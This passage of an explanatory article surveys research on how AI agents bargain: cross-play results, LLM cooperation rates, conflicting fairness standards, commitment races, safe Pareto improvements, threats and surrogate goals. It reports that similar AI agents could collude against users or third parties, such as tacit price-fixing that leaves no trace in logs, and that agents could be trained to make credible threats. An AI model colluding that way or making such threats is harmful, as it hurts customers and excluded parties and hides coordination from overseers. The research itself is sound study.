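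Good cross-play scores don't guarantee success with outsiders either. A standard agent averaged 20.99 points with agents from other runs that differed only in their random start, but 9.15 with twenty people from a board game club. The same people averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how robust such training methods are to differences in how developers implement them.

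Other-Play would solve only part of the problem of choosing a ratio. In Hanabi everyone wants the same score, and swapping the colours makes no difference. But Adam and Eve care which ratio they use, so training cannot treat different ratios as interchangeable labels. Other-Play's random relabelling might teach agents to treat both sides alike in symmetric problems, but it gives them no way to compare gains in asymmetric ones.

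### Models with no common lineage

Agents with no common lineage can still give fairly similar answers to open questions, but their willingness to cooperate varies widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%. Anthropic's models all fell between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%, so knowing the developer makes Anthropic's models much easier to predict than Google's.

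An agent facing such a range of partners cannot infer much about their choices from its own. If Claude Opus 4.6 decides to cooperate, that is poor evidence that GPT-5 Nano will do the same. Agents with no common lineage therefore have a greater need for an enforceable deal, and for a protocol or other convention that sets the ratio.

### The cost to people outside the deal

Agents that settle terms easily can also make deals that are efficient for them but harm everyone else. Each of the six efficient deals between Nadia's and Viktor's agents uses about 99 million of the 100 million tokens, which leaves almost nothing for Omar's checks or Rosa's build. If only Nadia's and Viktor's agents are copies of one model, they might quickly agree on a ratio that both consider fair and use up the budget before Omar's and Rosa's agents can object.

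Cooperation between sellers has the same problem. If two competing sellers both keep their prices high, each may earn more than if they undercut each other, but their customers pay the difference. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and recommend safeguards wherever developers use similarity to encourage cooperation.

This kind of collusion may be hard to detect because it doesn't require messages. Two copies that read the same market data could arrive at the same high price even if neither seller asked for it, and their logs would contain no agreement. Ballestero and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said companies need to ask whether their AI tools make it easier to coordinate with competitors.

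Including everyone in the deal may not solve the problem. Treutlein shows that cooperation between two agents can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. If agents left out of a smaller deal go back to pursuing their own goals, then every agreement among all the agents may be one that some group could improve on by leaving. Customers are in an even weaker position if no agent represents them, because a standard that compares only the sellers' gains doesn't count customers' losses.

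## What happens when the agents' standards conflict

Agents that take their standards from different formulas, conventions or training runs may apply different ratios to the same deal. Suppose Adam's standard in the Meeting Game is 3:2 and Eve's is 1:1, so Adam insists on location 7 and Eve insists on location 6. The table shows their payoffs, with Adam's first.

| | Eve goes to 6 | Eve goes to 7 |
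|---|---|---|
| Adam goes to 6 | 28, 26 | 4, 2 |
| Adam goes to 7 | 4, 2 | 34, 22 |

If neither yields, they get 4 and 2. Adam gives up a gain of 24 by holding out for six more points, and Eve gives up a gain of 20 by holding out for four more. They also fail if both yield, because Adam then goes to 6 and Eve to 7.

Insisting can still be a reasonable gamble. Adam gains 30 if he and Eve meet at location 7 and 24 if they meet at location 6. He does better by insisting on location 7 if he thinks the chance that Eve will yield is above 4/9, or about 44%. For Eve the threshold is 5/11, or about 45%. If each thinks the other has a 50% chance of yielding, both will insist and they won't meet.

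### Learners from separate training runs

Stastny and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms designed for cooperation avoid this kind of failure. They trained agents in pairs, then matched agents from different pairs without further training.

Two of the four games have one obvious way to cooperate. These are the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. The other two are bargaining problems. In one, the players repeatedly choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. Going to Bach together gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, going to Stravinsky together gives them 2 each, and going to different concerts gives them nothing. The other is a new coin game with shared coins, which the players can collect only by stepping on them together. Always collecting the shared coins gives the largest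 total payoff but benefits one player more. A more equal arrangement lets the less favoured player sometimes take a coin alone.

One of the algorithms, a form of tit-for-tat, uses an explicit standard. It learns to cooperate in a way that maximises a chosen measure of joint welfare, and to punish partners that deviate. Stastny and colleagues used two measures, the sum of payoffs and that sum minus a penalty for inequality. The other algorithm, LOLA, has no explicit standard. Each LOLA agent adjusts its behaviour to account for how its partner will learn in response.

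In the games with one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare measure, and much worse if they had different ones. LOLA agents were given no standard, but they could still fail because different runs had settled on different concerts. Chance differences in training can therefore cause the same conflict as a disagreement about fairness.

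The table shows the tit-for-tat agents' scores in the new coin game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and a score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two measures.

| First player's standard | Second player wants the largest total | Second player wants less inequality | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
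| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Conflicting standards did severe damage with the roles one way round (0.12) and almost none when they were swapped (0.92). This is probably because the agents sometimes mistook a different standard for cheating and punished it. A favoured player that wants the largest total will punish a partner that takes coins alone to reduce inequality. With the standards swapped, the favoured player would let its partner take those coins, but the partner doesn't try. Conflicting standards seem to do the most damage when each one favours the agent that holds it.

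These were small games, and each agent knew the other's rewards. Language models that can talk to each other seem less likely to end up without a deal. In the price negotiations described earlier, different developers' models always reached a deal, even when they divided the profit unevenly. But nobody had trained those models to hold out for a particular ratio.

### When both sides act on principle

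Birkeland (2011), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, shows how strong principles can prevent a deal that would benefit both sides. In one example, the first person produces three units worth 1/3 each and the second produces one unit worth 3, so they have 4 to divide. The first thinks shares should follow the number of units, and the second thinks they should follow market value. Each therefore claims three-quarters. In the model, a person's utility from a share *x* is

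(*x* − *β*(*x* − *s*)²)·*Y*,

where *s* is the share the person considers fair, *β* is how much fairness matters to them and *Y* is the total. No deal has a utility of zero.

An even split leaves each person short of their fair share by a quarter of the total, so its utility is proportional to 0.5 − *β*/16, which is positive only if *β* is below 8. If *β* is above 8 for both people, each needs more than half to prefer a deal to nothing, so they cannot agree. Birkeland cites two earlier experiments in which the average *β* was 6.0 and 7.7. At those averages, typical people with this disagreement would still make a deal, but would only slightly prefer it to nothing.

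People who care only about money can always agree in this model, and so can people who share a principle, however strongly they hold it. In an experiment that Birkeland describes, pairs earned money by typing and then bargained over the total. Of the 97 pairs whose members had typed different amounts or earned different rates, 49% split the total evenly. Yet only 4% of participants supported equal division as the fair principle in such cases, so many of the even splits may have been compromises between rival principles.

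Holding a principle strongly can still increase one side's share. In Birkeland's model, the Nash rule gives each person half when both care only about money (*β* = 0). If the first person's *β* rises to 7 and the other's stays at zero, the first person's share rises to about 68%. A developer could seek the same advantage by training an agent to reject any deal that is unfair by the agent's own standard. If the other side's developer does the same with a different standard, both sides may get nothing.

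### Committing to a standard early

Suppose Adam makes a public and irrevocable commitment to go to location 7. Eve's best reply is to go there too, since she gains 20 points instead of nothing. Adam gets six more points than he would at location 6. Eve could get four more than she would at location 7 by committing to location 6 first. A developer has an even stronger reason to do this, because committing its agents to a favourable ratio could improve their share of every later deal.

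These commitments conflict if both sides make them before learning what the other has done. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. If checking the other side's commitment takes time, both may commit before they have checked, and their demands will total 120% of the resource.

Letting agents read each other's code doesn't necessarily prevent this. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) describe two assistants choosing a meeting time for their users. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth nothing to either. Each user submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a slot.

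Suppose each user expects the other's program to demand its own favourite slot but give in to a program that can never yield. Each user's best reply is then to submit a program that never yields, and if both do, the meeting never happens. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* warns that transparency may make aggressive commitments more attractive by making them more credible.

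### Accepting more than one standard

Stastny and colleagues propose "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one standard. Their version of the tit-for-tat agent starts with one welfare measure from a list it finds acceptable. If its partner seems to be following a different measure, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only behaviour it identifies as cheating.

In the coin game, the worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second player accepted either standard, and to 0.91 when the first player did. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the agents' lists of accepted standards had nothing in common.

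But flexible agents are easy to exploit. If Adam accepts 3:2 or 1:1 and Eve accepts only 1:1, they will always settle on location 6. Eve gains from having the shorter list, so each agent has a reason to shorten its own. They may then end up with no standard in common.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off has a limit that better design cannot remove. Suppose going to 6 and going to 7 are both equilibria, so neither agent can gain by being the only one to abandon either arrangement. If Adam follows his part of the second arrangement while Eve follows her part of the first, he cannot get more than 28, or he would have a reason to abandon the first. Eve cannot get more than 22, or she would have a reason to abandon the second. An agent could be more accommodating than this, but its partners would then gain by departing from its standard.

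### Bargaining over the rule

Agents could also negotiate about which rule to use. In 1986 the economist Eric van Damme studied a procedure in which two bargainers each name a rule. If the rules select different deals, the bargainers remove every option that gives either side more than it would get under its own rule, then apply both rules to what remains. They repeat this until both rules select the same deal.

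Suppose Adam and Eve can use lotteries, and Adam names the Nash rule while Eve names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The Nash rule gives gains of (30, 20), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives about (26.9, 22.1). They then remove every option that gives Adam more than 30 or Eve more than 22.1. The Nash choice stays the same, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice moves to about (28.5, 21.0), because Eve's ideal gain has shrunk by a larger proportion than Adam's. Another round moves it to about (29.3, 20.5), and further rounds bring it closer to (30, 20). Van Damme proved that, within a broad class of rules that do not depend on units, the Nash rule is the best one to name.

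The procedure fails if Adam names the proportional rule with weights of 3:2, which selects (30, 20), and Eve names the egalitarian rule, which selects (24, 24). Removing the options that give Adam more than 30 or Eve more than 24 leaves both outcomes available. Both rules satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, so their choices stay the same no matter how often the agents repeat the step.

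DiGiovanni and colleagues consider a related problem, in which agents list the deals they would accept and a rule then picks one from the overlap. They show that agents can get the same result under any such rule by adjusting their lists. An agent can therefore concede on the rule without losing anything, but this does not settle the dispute over which deals to accept.

### Making failure less costly

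In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) instead propose safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents play so that nobody does worse than they would have otherwise, however they would have played. The agents don't have to agree on who is right or on how likely they are to clash.

One way to do this is to replace the original choice with a choice between symbols, or tokens. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends this method to agents that can pay each other. Adam and Eve can use the extended method in the Meeting Game if the points are money and they would otherwise insist on 6 or 7. They first make binding commitments about what will follow from each combination of numbers, and then each secretly writes down 6 or 7.

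| What they write | Gains without the agreement | Gains with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write 6 | 24, 24 | 28, 24 |
| Both write 7 | 30, 20 | 30, 22 |
| They write different numbers | 0, 0 | 20, 12 |

If Adam and Eve write the same number, they go to location 8, which has the largest total gain. Adam then pays Eve 8 points if they both wrote 6, or 6 points if they both wrote 7. If they write different numbers, they hold a lottery with an 8/13 chance of meeting at location 8, and Adam pays Eve about 2.2 points whatever the result. These figures are averages over the lottery.

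The agreement turns each of Adam's gains *g* into *g*/3 + 20, and each of Eve's into *g*/2 + 12. These changes of scale don't affect how either agent ranks its gambles. Adam still does better by insisting if Eve's chance of yielding is above 4/9, and Eve's threshold is still 5/11. They should therefore clash as often as before, but they now lose much less when they do.

Payments are essential in this example. Without them, nobody can raise one agent's gains at 6 or 7 without hurting the other agent. Both outcomes would have to stay fixed, and the only change of scale that keeps two different gains fixed is one that changes nothing. So the agents need something they can transfer, like money, even though they don't need a shared standard of fairness.

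Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on random two-player games, generating 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between players made safe improvements through tokens much more common and larger, but also tended to make choosing among them harder. In the Meeting Game, for example, Adam and Eve could instead add one point to every gain, which would give Eve more if both wrote 6 but less if both wrote 7. They may therefore argue over which improvement to use, and a standard of comparison would help them decide.

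DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Their programs first work out what would happen if each followed its original plan. If the plans clash, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. Otherwise, the original plans go ahead.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, both programs can be willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least the payoff from the efficient deal it likes least. In the meeting example, this guarantees each user a payoff of 1, which they can get from slot 3. The main assumption is that a program does not expect its willingness to accept this fallback to make others bargain harder.

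How much the guarantee is worth depends on how much the agents already agree on. If Adam and Eve have narrowed the choice to locations 6 and 7 and lotteries over the two, the guarantee gives Adam a gain of at least 24 and Eve at least 20, so each gets at least as much as under the other's standard. They could reach exactly those gains through a lottery that leaves them apart 10% of the time. But if all ten locations are still possible, Adam's worst efficient deal is location 2 and Eve's is location 10, and the guarantee gives Adam only two points and Eve nothing. An approximate standard that rules out extreme deals can therefore be valuable even if it doesn't settle the final choice.

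Agents may also demand more when failure is less harmful. An agent that would normally ask for 50% might ask for 60% if it expects a safe improvement to limit the damage from a clash. Its partner then has a reason to reject the improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that agents may have to show that the other side's participation does not raise their demands. It is an open question whether they must also make the same demands they would have made if they had known the other side would refuse.

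### Threats and the disagreement point

Agents who accept the same ratio can still disagree about where to measure gains from. Suppose Adam and Eve both accept 3:2, but Adam threatens that if talks fail, he will do something that lowers Eve's score by 10 points and his own by 3. If they measure gains from staying at home, the rule selects location 7, where Adam gains 30 and Eve gains 20. If they measure from the threatened outcome, location 8 gives them gains of 39 and 26, also in the ratio 3:2. Adam can therefore argue for location 8 within the standard they share.

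Eve can answer with a threat that would lower Adam's score by 15 points and her own by 2. If they carried out both threats, Adam would be 18 points worse off than at home and Eve 12. Location 7 offers Adam a gain of 48 and Eve a gain of 32 from that point, so the rule selects it again. The two threats cancel out, but failing to agree would now be much worse for both agents.

The writer Diffractor discusses this problem in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, starting from a rule called the CoCo value. It divides the surplus evenly after each side chooses the fallback that most improves its position relative to the other's. The rule therefore rewards agents for inventing ways to hurt each other. If one side gains an option that costs it nothing and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the first side can demand $500 for not using it.

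Diffractor proposes measuring gains only from a fallback that is an equilibrium, possibly one that uses a shared coin toss. Each side's action must be its best response if talks fail. Adam's threat doesn't qualify because he would lose three points by carrying it out, so he would rather stay at home. Diffractor then divides the surplus evenly, but agents could use the same fallback and divide the surplus 3:2.

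This test has gaps. It doesn't exclude a threat if the agent is indifferent between carrying it out and not, since that agent has no reason to do anything else. Diffractor also acknowledges that there may be many equilibria to choose from. In the Meeting Game, both agents going to 6 is an equilibrium and so is both going to 7, so they could repeat their original disagreement when choosing the fallback. With more than two agents, it is also unclear what a group should expect if it fails to agree with the rest. A reader replying to the post adds that agents would have a reason to change their preferences before bargaining. For example, a developer could train an agent to want to carry out its threats, which would make those threats pass the test.

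Surrogate goals can make threats less harmful without requiring the agents to agree on a disagreement point. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob can tell his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If Bob's agent refuses and she burns the money, his business is unharmed.

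Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways to give language models such a goal, using 101 scenarios that paired ordinary threats with equally costly threats to burn money. Simply describing the goal in a prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning or a three-step method. In the three-step method, one prompt checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, a second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and a third generates a response to the rewritten version. The third prompt leaves out the original scenario, so the model cannot dismiss the threat as harmless. This method also had the fewest side effects on other tasks.

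If Bob's agent responds equally to both threats, Alice has no reason to threaten to burn money rather than to run the adverts. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes surrogate goals that matter slightly more to the agent than its original ones. Alice must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal, or she will go back to threatening to run the adverts.
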